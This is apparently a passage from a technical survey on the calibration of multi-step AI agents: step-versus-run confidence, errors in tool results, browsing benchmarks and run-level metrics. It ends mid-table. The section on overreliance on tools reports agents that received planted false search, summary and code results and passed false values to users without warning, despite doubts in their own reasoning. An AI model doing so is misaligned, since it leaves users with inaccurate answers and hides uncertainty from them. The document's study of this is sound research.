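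We need a rule that links the outcomes of the steps to the outcome of the run. Suppose for now that a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do, so that $Y=Y_1\times Y_2\times\cdots\times Y_T$. Multiplying the step confidences then gives a simple forecast of the run's success, but this forecast may not be calibrated even if each step's confidence is.

### Two steps and one coin

Lin and colleagues use a fair coin to show that calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole run. Suppose a single flip decides both steps of a run, and both succeed on heads and fail on tails. The agent states 50% for each step, which is calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If step 1 instead succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, 50% is still calibrated for each step, but the run never succeeds. The stated confidences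 are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only these confidences can be right in both.

For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the exact result is

$$\Pr(Y_1=1,Y_2=1)=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With both rates at 0.9 and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.837, compared with 0.81 from the product alone.

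That difference is small, and with two such steps it can't be large, because the task's true success rate must lie between 0.8 and 0.9. The range widens quickly as steps are added. If each of 20 steps succeeds in 95% of runs, the whole task succeeds in 95% of runs when the same runs fail at every step, in 36% when the steps are independent, and in none when every run fails at exactly one step. A confidence of 95% at every step is calibrated in all three cases.

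Knowing the correlation between every pair of steps is also not enough to calculate how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose steps 1 and 2 each succeed half the time, independently of each other, and step 3 succeeds exactly when the first two have the same result. Every pair of steps is uncorrelated, but all three succeed in 1/4 of runs, twice the 1/8 obtained by multiplying their individual success rates.

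Positively correlated errors typically raise the chance of success above the independent product. If the average number of failures stays the same, correlation tends to bunch them together in fewer runs, which leaves more runs with no failure. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) argues that correlation has the opposite effect. The paper correctly notes that positively correlated errors increase the variance of the number of failed steps, but this extra variance typically comes from the bunching. In the example with two rates of 0.9, the paper's formula puts success at no more than 0.797, when the exact value is 0.837.

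Their own data don't show a need for an extra penalty on long tasks. Across ten open models, the success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. If the failure rate per minute of human time had been constant, the success rate on those longer tasks would have been less than 1%.

### Two errors in the product

Let $p_t$ be the share of runs in which step $t$ succeeds, and $R$ the share of runs that succeed as a whole. Lin and colleagues split the error of the product into two parts:

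$$\prod_t c_t-R=\underbrace{\Bigl(\prod_t c_t-\prod_t p_t\Bigr)}_{\text{confidence error}}-\underbrace{\Bigl(R-\prod_t p_t\Bigr)}_{\text{dependence error}}$$

The confidence error is the difference between the agent's stated confidence and how often its steps succeed. Slight overconfidence at each step compounds quickly. Suppose each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time and the agent states 98%. It is off by only three percentage points per step, but the product of its stated confidences is 0.67, while the product of the true success rates is 0.36.

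The dependence error would remain even if every $c_t$ equalled the true rate $p_t$. Positive dependence between steps makes the product of the true rates lower than the task's actual success rate, which offsets some of the overconfidence. The two errors could cancel, making an agent's average forecast correct, but that forecast could become inaccurate on tasks of a different length.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 99% accuracy per step, and half are hard, with 91%. Steps within a task are independent. Average step accuracy is then 95%, and 48% of 20-step runs succeed. The table compares three ways of stating confidence.

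| Stated step confidence | Calibrated at each step? | Product over 20 steps | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 on every task | No | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 on every task | Yes | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 on easy tasks, 0.91 on hard ones | Yes | 0.82 or 0.15 | 0.82 or 0.15 |

In this example, an agent that always states 0.95 is as well calibrated at the step level as one that adjusts its confidence to the task's difficulty. Only the agent that adjusts is also well calibrated for the whole run, because the steps depend on each other only through difficulty, which its confidences already reflect. If early mistakes also caused later ones, knowing the difficulty would not be enough.

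Better step calibration therefore removes only part of the problem. Lin and colleagues derive a limit on how far the product can be off on average, but that limit depends on how strongly the confidences within a run vary together, which step calibration does not determine. They list a corresponding limit on the product's miscalibration as an open problem.

Some methods don't multiply step scores. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) describes using the lowest step score as the score for the whole response, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates confidence from the whole trajectory. Using the lowest score amounts to assuming that failures at different steps overlap as much as possible. For 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, it gives 95%, which is right only if the same runs fail at every step.

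### The exact product needs an error-free past

Multiplying does work with the conditional probabilities from the previous section. If $q_k$ is one minus the hazard at step $k$, then $R=q_1\times q_2\times\cdots\times q_T$. In the coin example, $q_1$ is 1/2 in both versions, and $q_2$ is 1 when the steps succeed or fail together and 0 when exactly one of them succeeds.

An agent's stated confidence in a step usually isn't conditional on its earlier steps being correct, because the agent doesn't know whether they were. The agent that searched for flights to the wrong San José saw an ordinary list of fares. To be calibrated, its confidence in the next step would have to average over all the runs that look like this one, including those with a hidden mistake.

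The difference between $q_k$ and $p_k$ has a simple form. Lin and colleagues define the prefix coupling $\rho_k$ as the correlation between success at step $k$ and the event that every earlier step succeeded. If $R_{k-1}$ is the probability of that event, then

$$q_k=p_k+\rho_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)\left(\frac{1}{R_{k-1}}-1\right)}$$

The term in large brackets grows as error-free runs become rarer. With $p_k=0.95$ and a weak coupling of 0.1, the difference is 0.007 when 90% of runs are still error-free. Later in the run, when 36% are, it is 0.029, about four times as large. These differences accumulate over the steps.

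Adding up the absolute differences gives an upper limit on the dependence error. In a 20-step example with $q_k$ and $p_k$ near 0.9, Lin and colleagues find that this limit exceeds 1 once the coupling reaches about 0.13. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the limit is then useless, although the exact formula still holds.

Estimating each $q_k$ directly from data avoids the limit, but after enough steps few error-free runs are left to estimate from. Suppose there are 1,000 recorded runs, with a constant 5% chance of a first error at each step. About 358 runs are still error-free after 20 steps, 77 after 50 and 6 after 100. The standard error of the estimate of this chance rises from 0.7 percentage points at the first step to 2.5 after 50 steps and 9 after 100, which is larger than the 5% being estimated. Checking calibration separately at each confidence level would split the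 remaining runs into even smaller groups.

### Four unrelated questions in a row

Lin and colleagues measured both errors in a deliberately simple setting. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, chains of four unrelated questions and counted a chain as a success only if all four answers were right. Each chain contained either school mathematics problems or trivia, and the model saw the questions either in one shared context or in four separate ones. This made four conditions, with 150 chains in each.

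| Condition | Accuracy per question | ECE per question | Chains fully correct | ECE of the product | ECE of a fitted combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, shared context | 0.782 | 0.175 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.145 |
| Mathematics, separate contexts | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.380 | 0.528 | 0.039 |
| Trivia, shared context | 0.740 | 0.159 | 0.293 | 0.361 | 0.132 |
| Trivia, separate contexts | 0.730 | 0.203 | 0.287 | 0.466 | 0.175 |

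Multiplying the steps' confidences raised the expected calibration error from 0.16–0.20 to 0.36–0.53. The model's stated confidence was 90% to 98% on answers that were right less than 80% of the time, so the predicted success rate for whole chains was 65% to 91%, while the actual rate was 29% to 42%.

The forecast success rate was too high mainly because the stated confidences were too high. For mathematics in a shared context, the forecast, which is the product of the stated confidences, averaged 0.840. The product of the true accuracies was 0.372, and the actual success rate was 0.420. Overconfidence added 0.468 to the forecast, and positive dependence between steps offset only 0.048 of that.

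The fitted combination in the last column supports the same reading. It is a logistic regression on the length of the chain and the mean, minimum, maximum and product of the four confidences. It removed most of the error even though it does not model dependence between steps.

Mathematics in a shared context was also the only condition with a measurable correlation between errors, at 0.089 (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159). One such result in four tests is weak evidence. The questions were unrelated and no answer fed into the next, so it is unsurprising that dependence was hard to find. Since the step confidences were badly calibrated from the start, the experiment also can't show how much error would remain if they were well calibrated.

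### Dependence between an agent's actions

In a real run, later steps use earlier results, so Lin and colleagues repeated the measurement on the ALFWorld household tasks. They counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen the remaining plan. For Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the step accuracies was 0.490 after 20 steps, but 0.622 of runs were still free of errors. After 50 steps, the product was 0.139 and the error-free share was 0.274. The product was too low both times, as expected under positive dependence. The upper limit on the dependence error was 0.233 at 20 steps, where the actual error was 0.132. At 50 steps, the limit was 0.757, which is too high to be informative.

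The realised figures are rates of error-free records, not of task success. About 249 of the 512 runs failed, and the published numbers imply that roughly 68 of those (27%) contained no labelled error. The figure of 0.274 therefore appears to cover only runs that lasted the full 50 steps, nearly all of which failed. The measurement shows how step labels combine but does not test a forecast of task success.

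Steps can be dependent because some games are harder than others or because one mistake leads to the next. To separate the two, Lin and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same game. For Qwen, the prefix coupling fell from 0.079 across all games to 0.035 within games, which suggests that differences in difficulty accounted for more than half of the coupling.

| A step counts as correct if the action | Coupling within games, Qwen3.5-9B | Coupling within games, Llama-3.1-8B |
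|---|---|---|
| does not lengthen the remaining plan | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| is admissible in the game | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| makes strict progress | 0.395 | 0.265 |

The 95% interval for Llama's 0.021 includes zero, and the one for Qwen's 0.035 barely excludes it. All the other intervals lie clearly above zero. About 96% of steps pass the most lenient test, which leaves few failures to correlate. The measured dependence on the same runs can therefore be negligible or substantial, depending on the label.

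The confidence error also changed direction. The model was overconfident about each answer in the question chains, but in ALFWorld, Qwen's stated confidence was below the measured accuracy at all 50 step positions, by 0.225 on average over the first ten. Accuracy was near 0.96, so stated confidence was roughly 0.74, and multiplying that over ten steps gives about 0.05. Both errors make the product too low in ALFWorld. But a stricter label would lower the measured accuracy, and the same stated confidence might then count as overconfidence.

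### What counts as a correct step?

The flight booking from the previous section shows how much depends on this choice. The agent searched for flights to the wrong city and then did everything else properly. Assume that the ticket is non-refundable and the user can afford only one. The table shows the label each step gets under three conventions.

| Step | Did it achieve its own goal? | Is it free of earlier errors? | Could the run still succeed afterwards? |
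|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights to SJC | No | No | Yes |
| Remove afternoon flights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Choose the cheapest fare | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pay | Yes | No | No |

Sinha and colleagues used the local convention in their running-sum task, giving credit for a correct addition to a wrong total. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead counted every later step that depended on a wrong step as wrong too, until the agent corrected the error or moved on to an independent subtask. This rule makes labelling more consistent, but it also makes the labels positively dependent, because a single mistake produces a string of negative labels.

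Fan and colleagues had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs of tool-using agents. Two experts, who could consult official solutions and the labels of three models, agreed on 89.1% of steps. When a separate group labelled 100 of the runs without the models' labels, it agreed with the final labels on 84.1% of steps. The noise in even careful human labels is therefore large compared with the few percentage points of miscalibration that matter over a long run.

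Their data also contradict the assumption that a run succeeds only if every step does. Across four sets of tasks, between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were incorrect. In simulated customer-service conversations, successful runs averaged 12.6 steps, 8% of them incorrect, or about one mistake per run. In failed runs, between 25.5% and 64.3% of the steps were correct. If an agent can recover from mistakes, even the exact product of the step probabilities gives only the probability of an error-free run, which is lower than the probability of success.

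Some steps are neither right nor wrong. Fan and colleagues use a neutral label for actions such as opening a valid address that returns an error page, or running a search whose value becomes clear only if the agent later uses the results. A confidence between 0 and 1 that such a step is "correct" has no obvious meaning. Step accuracy can also mislead when comparing agents. The smallest of their five models had the lowest success rate but relatively high step accuracy, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks and so had fewer chances to make further mistakes.

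When researchers have no correctness labels for individual steps, they sometimes score the confidence at each step against the final answer. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) uses this method and reports that ECE rises steadily with each step of a written mathematics solution. Under this scoring, a correct first step counts as a failure if the model makes a mistake at the end. The paper acknowledges that its figures measure how well step confidence predicts eventual success and are not direct evidence about the calibration of individual steps.

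Labelling each step by whether the run can still succeed, as in the last column of the flight table, links the steps to the outcome by definition. This is an advantage of the convention, and it holds because a run succeeds exactly when it can still succeed after its final step. Lin and colleagues note that this rules out the version of the coin example in which the run always fails. In that version, success is impossible from the start, so step 1 always gets the label 0 and a confidence of 50% is no longer calibrated.

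Step calibration can fail to carry over to the run even when each step is judged by whether the run can still succeed after it, so the conclusion that the local convention causes the failure goes too far. In the version where both steps succeed on heads, half of the runs can still succeed after step 1, and the same half can after step 2. A confidence of 50% is therefore still calibrated for both steps, but the product is 1/4 when the true success rate is 1/2. Under this convention, the product of the true step rates can't be higher than the run's success rate, but it can be lower. For the product to be exact, each confidence must apply only to runs that could still succeed before the step, as the conditional probabilities in the chain rule do.

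Nobody can observe these labels during the run. Whether success is still possible depends on everything the agent might do next, so estimating the label is nearly as hard as forecasting success. Researchers can estimate an agent's chances from a given step by restarting it many times from a saved state and counting how often it succeeds. This takes many partial runs for every step they want to label, and it works only if they can restore the state, as they can in a simulated kitchen but not after the agent has sent a real email.

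## How do tools change an agent's confidence?

Whether a run can still succeed often depends on facts outside the model, which an agent learns through tools. Suppose a user asks what it costs to renew an adult passport by post. The agent remembers a fee, suspects it has gone up and runs a search. The tool might return last year's fee (a stale result), the basic fee without the postal charge (partial), two pages with different totals (conflicting), or a child's fee under the adult heading (wrong). All four look like ordinary results and trigger no error message.

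Inspecting the model can show how sure it is that a fee has changed, but not whether the government office has updated its website. Lin and colleagues therefore treat noisy tools and changing environments as a source of uncertainty that inspecting the model cannot estimate. To judge a tool's result, the agent needs other information, such as a date, a second source or a record of how often the tool has been wrong.

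### Four judgements around one tool call

A confidence of 90% in the passport search could refer to any of four claims.

| Claim | What would make it true here |
|---|---|
| The call is needed | The fee that the agent remembers is out of date or incomplete |
| The arguments are right | The query specifies the right country, an adult passport and renewal by post |
| The result is true | The returned fee is the one now in force |
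| The final answer is right | The total that the agent reports is what the user will pay |

Any of these can be true while another is false. The search for flights to the wrong San José returned true fares in reply to a wrong argument. An agent can also give the right answer after a false result, if it relies on its memory instead, or the wrong answer after a true one, if it adds the postal charge twice. The last two claims are linked by

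$$\Pr(\text{right})=\Pr(\text{true})\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{true})+\Pr(\text{false})\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{false})$$

where "true" and "false" describe the result and "right" describes the final answer.

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) measured accuracy separately after true and false evidence. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered 920 yes/no health questions with no document, with a web page supporting the correct answer, or with a page contradicting it. The confidence score was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer.

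| Evidence | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 82.4% | 0.151 | 98% |
| Correct page | 91.6% | 0.057 | 97% |
| Wrong page | 42.5% | 0.456 | 88% |

The last column is the sum of the other two, and is exact if the models were overconfident at every confidence level. Compared with no document, a wrong page lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points and confidence by only about 10. If one page in ten is wrong, these figures imply 87% accuracy and 96% mean confidence. If three in ten are wrong, accuracy drops to 77%, but mean confidence only to 95%.

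All six models also answered every question with both pages in the prompt. Mean accuracy was 82.5% with the correct page first and 71.4% with the wrong page first, and the ECE doubled from 0.084 to 0.168. Reversing the order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. *NOVA* (2026) argues that contradictory passages are too unstable a basis for confidence, and trains models to fall back on their own knowledge when passages disagree. The paper accepts the risk that one of the passages may be correct and the model's knowledge may be out of date.

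### How often agents pass on a false result

Answering yes or no about a page someone else chose is simpler than an agent's usual task, in which it chooses its own queries and can search again if a result looks odd. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted errors in what tools returned to 14 models. They rewrote search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. They also changed a central claim in summaries a second model had written, and altered the numbers a code interpreter printed.

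| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Error reached the final answer | Same, on questions the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries from a second model | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code interpreter | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column covers only questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. It is the better measure of misplaced trust, because an agent that doesn't know the answer has good reason to rely on its tool. In a short check of the search task, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had rates of 33% to 40% on such questions, so the problem is not limited to small models.

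Agents often made more tool calls when the results were false, and some questioned a result in their written reasoning or stated the correct value. They still gave the user the false value, usually without a warning, so someone who read only the final answer would rarely learn of these doubts. Yang and colleagues did not collect confidence figures. Telling agents to verify results reduced the problem for all three tools and mostly preserved accuracy when the results were correct.

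### Search and code: the pilot study

Does the effect on confidence depend on the kind of tool? Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, distinguish two kinds. **Evidence tools**, such as web search, retrieve outside information that may be noisy or irrelevant. **Verification tools**, such as a code interpreter, execute something and return a definite result or an error. Their pilot study used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, in three set-ups:

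- **No tool.** The model answered from its own knowledge.
- **Prompted tool use.** The same model received instructions for calling the tool.
- **Trained tool use.** Reinforcement learning had taught the model to use the tool over several turns.

The search tasks came from Natural Questions, which contains factual questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. The code tasks came from the AIME mathematics competitions of 2024 and 2025 and from MATH-500, an easier set of problems.

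Xuan and colleagues measured the mean confidence on incorrect predictions (MCIP):

$$\mathrm{MCIP}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}\hat p_i$$

Here $W$ is the set of questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups, and $\hat p_i$ is its stated confidence on question $i$. Each cell of the table gives the MCIP, with accuracy on the full set in brackets.

| Tool and questions | No tool | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
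|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code, and the differences between no tool and trained tool use were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to feedback. A program with a mistake may crash, so the agent can see that something is wrong, whereas a search nearly always returns something. The agent may then be more confident simply because it searched, even if the pages don't support its answer.

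### Is the kind of tool really the cause?

The pilot study tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the subject may account for some of the contrast between the tools. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of agents that forecast real events, found that the same kind of tool, search, helped on macroeconomics and sport but was often neutral or harmful on politics and on science and technology.

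The trained agents also differ from the untrained model in their weights, and no group received similar training without a tool. Even the prompted comparison changes more than access to a tool. *Nudgeability* (2026) compared models' answers with and without a tool definition in the prompt, on questions they answered without using the tool. Across eight models, between 3% and 21% of the answers that were correct without the definition became wrong when it was included.

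The choice of measure matters even more. MCIP ignores correct answers, so a model that states 95% confidence on every question has an MCIP of 0.95 whether it is right 10% or 95% of the time. We can estimate the signed gap between confidence and accuracy by subtracting accuracy from MCIP, if we assume the model is equally confident in all its answers. For the trained agents, this estimate is within about 0.03 of the ECE that Xuan and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper.

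| Estimated signed gap | No tool | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

On this estimate, search reduced overconfidence on Natural Questions because accuracy rose much more than confidence. It hardly changed overconfidence on HotpotQA. Giving the untrained model a code interpreter increased overconfidence on all three mathematics sets because accuracy fell more than confidence. Only the trained agents were less overconfident with code, and they still stated an average confidence of 87% to 89% when they were wrong. On AIME 2024, the trained agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.489, which is no better than chance.

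The two kinds of tool also overlap. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. A search can verify a claim if the agent looks up the original document. It may be more accurate to classify individual calls by whether they could expose a mistake. Agents can also trust an interpreter too much. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted altered numbers far more often when a code tool returned them than when a user supplied the same numbers. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found that accuracy in mathematics fell both when models trusted code results completely and when they disregarded them.

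Another result from Xuan and colleagues suggests that the quality of the evidence matters more than the kind of tool. When their trained 3-billion-parameter search agent answered SimpleQA questions using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, its accuracy was 34.8% and its ECE was 0.610. With a commercial web search service, accuracy was 76.2% and ECE was 0.213. Mean confidence was probably about 96% with Wikipedia and 97% with web search, so calibration improved because more answers were correct. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports results consistent with this. Its models were strongly overconfident when every retrieved document was irrelevant, but well calibrated, and often slightly underconfident, when at least one was relevant.

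### Calibration on browsing benchmarks

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check but very hard to find on the web. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) presents 289 questions of the same type for the Chinese web and reports that search increased calibration error. In its main example, DeepSeek-R1's error rose from 59% to 65%.

| System | Accuracy | Calibration error |
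|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no search | 23.2% | 59% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning product, with search | 7.6% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no search | 8.7% | 72% |
| DeepSeek's standard product, with search | 4.8% | 66% |
| OpenAI DeepResearch, with search | 42.9% | 9% |

These systems were overconfident throughout, but search lowered DeepSeek-R1's mean confidence from about 82% to 73%. Its calibration still got worse because its accuracy fell by 16 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unreliable pages overrode correct knowledge, and note that DeepSeek's products searched only once per question. The standard DeepSeek model's calibration error was lower with search.

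Across the whole study, calibration error averages 49% for the nine search products and 67% for the fifteen models without browsing. This does not prove that search helps, because the two groups contain different models and were scored differently. The automatic grader for the models without browsing counted a missing confidence as 100%, while people read the search products' answers.

A cleaner comparison keeps the agent, questions and documents the same and changes only the search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this with 830 BrowseComp questions and a collection of about 100,000 documents. It tests each agent with both a traditional keyword search and a stronger one that matches text by meaning.

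| Model | Accuracy, keyword → stronger search | Calibration error, keyword → stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 35.4% | 69.0% → 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 22.0% → 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% → 36.8% | 29.8% → 24.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 13.5% → 9.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 12.6% → 16.8% |

Better search improved accuracy in every row and calibration in all but the last. With the same keyword search, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were almost equally accurate, yet their calibration errors differed by 47 points. Both the model and the evidence therefore affect calibration, so knowing that an agent uses search is not enough to predict how well calibrated it will be.

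Badly calibrated confidence can still be useful for ranking answers. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 on BrowseComp and found that answers with a stated confidence of 90% to 94% were right at most 53% of the time. But accuracy was close to zero below 70% confidence, and above 95% it was more than twice the overall average. The researchers therefore used stated confidence to decide when to try again. Gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 33.8% to 52.1% when it restarted until its confidence passed a threshold, which took 3.8 attempts per question on average. A majority vote over ten attempts reached only 47.5%.

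*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about invented financial documents. Each model answered every question three times, using file-reading and search tools. The models had either only the relevant documents or a full folder that also contained irrelevant ones. Averaging over the confidence bands that Sánchez reports for two of the models gives the following figures.

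| Model | Documents | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Relevant only | 82.9% | 98.5% | +16 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Full folder | 78.9% | 97.7% | +19 |
| Fable 5 | Relevant only | 89.4% | 91.8% | +2 |
| Fable 5 | Full folder | 80.5% | 88.2% | +8 |

The last row covers the 118 answers for which Fable 5 stated a confidence. With the full folder, GPT-5.6-sol made three times as many tool calls per question, but its mean confidence fell by less than a point. Fable 5 was better calibrated. It gave less than 60% confidence to six answers, and only one of them was right.

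These gaps are probably overstated, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their format. Across all six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong in the full folder had at least 80% confidence, but a provisional regrading reduced that share to about half. The models had tools in both conditions, so the study measures the effect of harder searching, not of having tools.

### Uncertainty from users and tools

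In customer service, new information comes from a person as well as from databases. Oh and colleagues write the total uncertainty of a run as a sum:

$$U(\text{run})=U(\text{task and first request})+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[U(A_i)+U(O_i)\bigr]$$

Here $A_i$ is the agent's action at turn $i$, $O_i$ is the reply from the user or tool, and each term is conditional on what came before. The model's token probabilities describe its own actions directly, but they only predict the replies, which come from outside the model.

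Oh and colleagues tested how well an agent's model estimates the probability of a user's message. They used 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a set of simulated service conversations. The agent was either GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2.5, and the simulated user was always Kimi-K2.5. For each user message, they compared the probability under the agent's model with the probability under the simulated user that wrote it. The two probabilities differed markedly. A separate model instructed to predict the next message as a neutral observer came closer to the simulated user's probabilities in many cases.

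The comparison covered user messages but not tool results. Predictability would be a poor guide to whether a tool result is true anyway. An agent looking up fares would expect a list like the one it gets for the wrong San José, and would be surprised by a true report that the airport has closed.

They also tested whether the agent's uncertainty about its own actions could predict failure. One score averaged the improbability of the agent's tokens, and another averaged the confidence the agent stated at each turn.

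| Agent and subject | Tasks completed | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.580 |

Most of these values are not far above chance, and the last row depends on only four failed tasks. The prompt asked for the probability that the current response or action was correct, not that the task would succeed. An agent can be rightly confident that it should ask for an order number but have little idea whether it will solve the customer's problem.

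Averaging uncertainty over turns also doesn't credit an agent for reducing it with a good question. But falling uncertainty doesn't reliably indicate progress. In the telecom tasks, agents' uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones, perhaps because some had settled on a wrong diagnosis.

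## How is calibration measured over a whole run?

An agent's confidence in its next action is a poor guide to the outcome of the whole run. A researcher can instead ask for a forecast of final success at several points and compare each forecast with what happens in the end. Nobody then has to decide whether individual steps were correct. Lin and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure that works for any forecast, whether the agent states it or a separate program computes it:

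1. Choose the checkpoints by a rule that ignores the forecasts, such as "after every step".
2. At each checkpoint, record the probability that the whole run will succeed.
3. Let every run finish, whatever the forecasts are.
4. Give each forecast the outcome of its run, 1 for success and 0 for failure.
5. Compute the calibration error, the Brier score and the AUROC over all forecasts, and the signed gap at each step.
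6. Score a forecast based only on the number of steps so far in the same way.
7. Resample whole runs to see how much the results could vary by chance.

The wording of the question matters because rating the current response is different from forecasting whether the task will succeed. The agents that Oh and colleagues tested rated only their current response. Stopping runs early because of their forecasts also distorts the measurement. Suppose the agent that repairs the leap-year bug gives up whenever its forecast drops below 20%. All those runs count as failures, so its low forecasts look accurate even if half of the repairs would have worked. Outcome labels also need more care than they do for single questions, because one wrong label affects every forecast in its run.

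### Pooling the checkpoints

Let $y_j$ be the outcome of run $j$, $\hat R_{jt}$ the forecast at its checkpoint $t$, and $w_{jt}$ the weight of that forecast, with all weights adding up to 1. Sort the forecasts into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar value. The trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) is then

$$\mathrm{TC\text{-}ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{(j,t)\in B_m}w_{jt}\,(y_j-\hat R_{jt})\Bigr|$$

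If each of the $K$ forecasts has weight $1/K$, this is the ordinary ECE applied to all checkpoints at once. Longer runs then count for more because they contain more checkpoints. Every run counts equally if $w_{jt}=1/(N n_j)$, where $N$ is the number of runs and $n_j$ is the number of checkpoints in run $j$. Lin and colleagues report both versions, since the first describes the average checkpoint and the second describes the average run.

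The choice between weighting runs equally and weighting checkpoints equally makes a large difference when failed runs are long. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested an agent on the ALFWorld household tasks. The agent succeeded in 20.1% of its runs, but only about 5.7% of all steps belonged to a successful run. An agent that always forecast a 20% chance of success would be almost perfectly calibrated if each run counted equally, but overconfident by 14 percentage points if each checkpoint did.

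### Errors that cancel

Suppose ten runs of the repair agent reach checkpoint 1. Five of them submit a working patch before checkpoint 2. Of the five that continue, two succeed and three fail. The agent forecasts a 60% chance of success at every checkpoint it reaches.

| Checkpoint | Forecasts | Mean forecast | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
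| Both together | 15 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Nine of the 15 forecasts belong to successful runs, so the success rate is 60% and the TC-ECE is zero. Yet the agent is underconfident at the first checkpoint and overconfident at the second. If each run gets equal weight, the TC-ECE is 0.10, but we still can't tell from this value that the error changes direction.

The signed gap shows the direction if we compute it separately at each step, using only the runs that get that far.

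Another option is to compute the ECE separately for each checkpoint and report the average and the worst value, here 0.15 and 0.20. Errors at different checkpoints can't cancel in these figures, but small groups of runs produce large errors by chance. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten runs a 50% chance of success each, the observed success rate will differ from 50% by 12 percentage points on average. With 100 runs, the average difference is 4 points. The worst value may therefore come from the checkpoint with the fewest runs, even if the forecaster is equally well calibrated at every checkpoint.

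Lin and colleagues deal with this by simulating a null, the results to expect from a forecaster that is calibrated at every step. They repeat the simulation thousands of times, with the same numbers of runs and checkpoints as the real data, and each time compute the ratio of the worst group's ECE to the pooled ECE. The ratio from the real data is evidence of a problem at particular steps only if it exceeds nearly all the simulated ratios.

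### What pooling concealed on HotpotQA

Lin and colleagues applied the procedure to 300 questions from HotpotQA. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, could search for an article by title or give its final answer, and had at most six steps. It made 954 forecasts and answered 65.7% of the questions correctly.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
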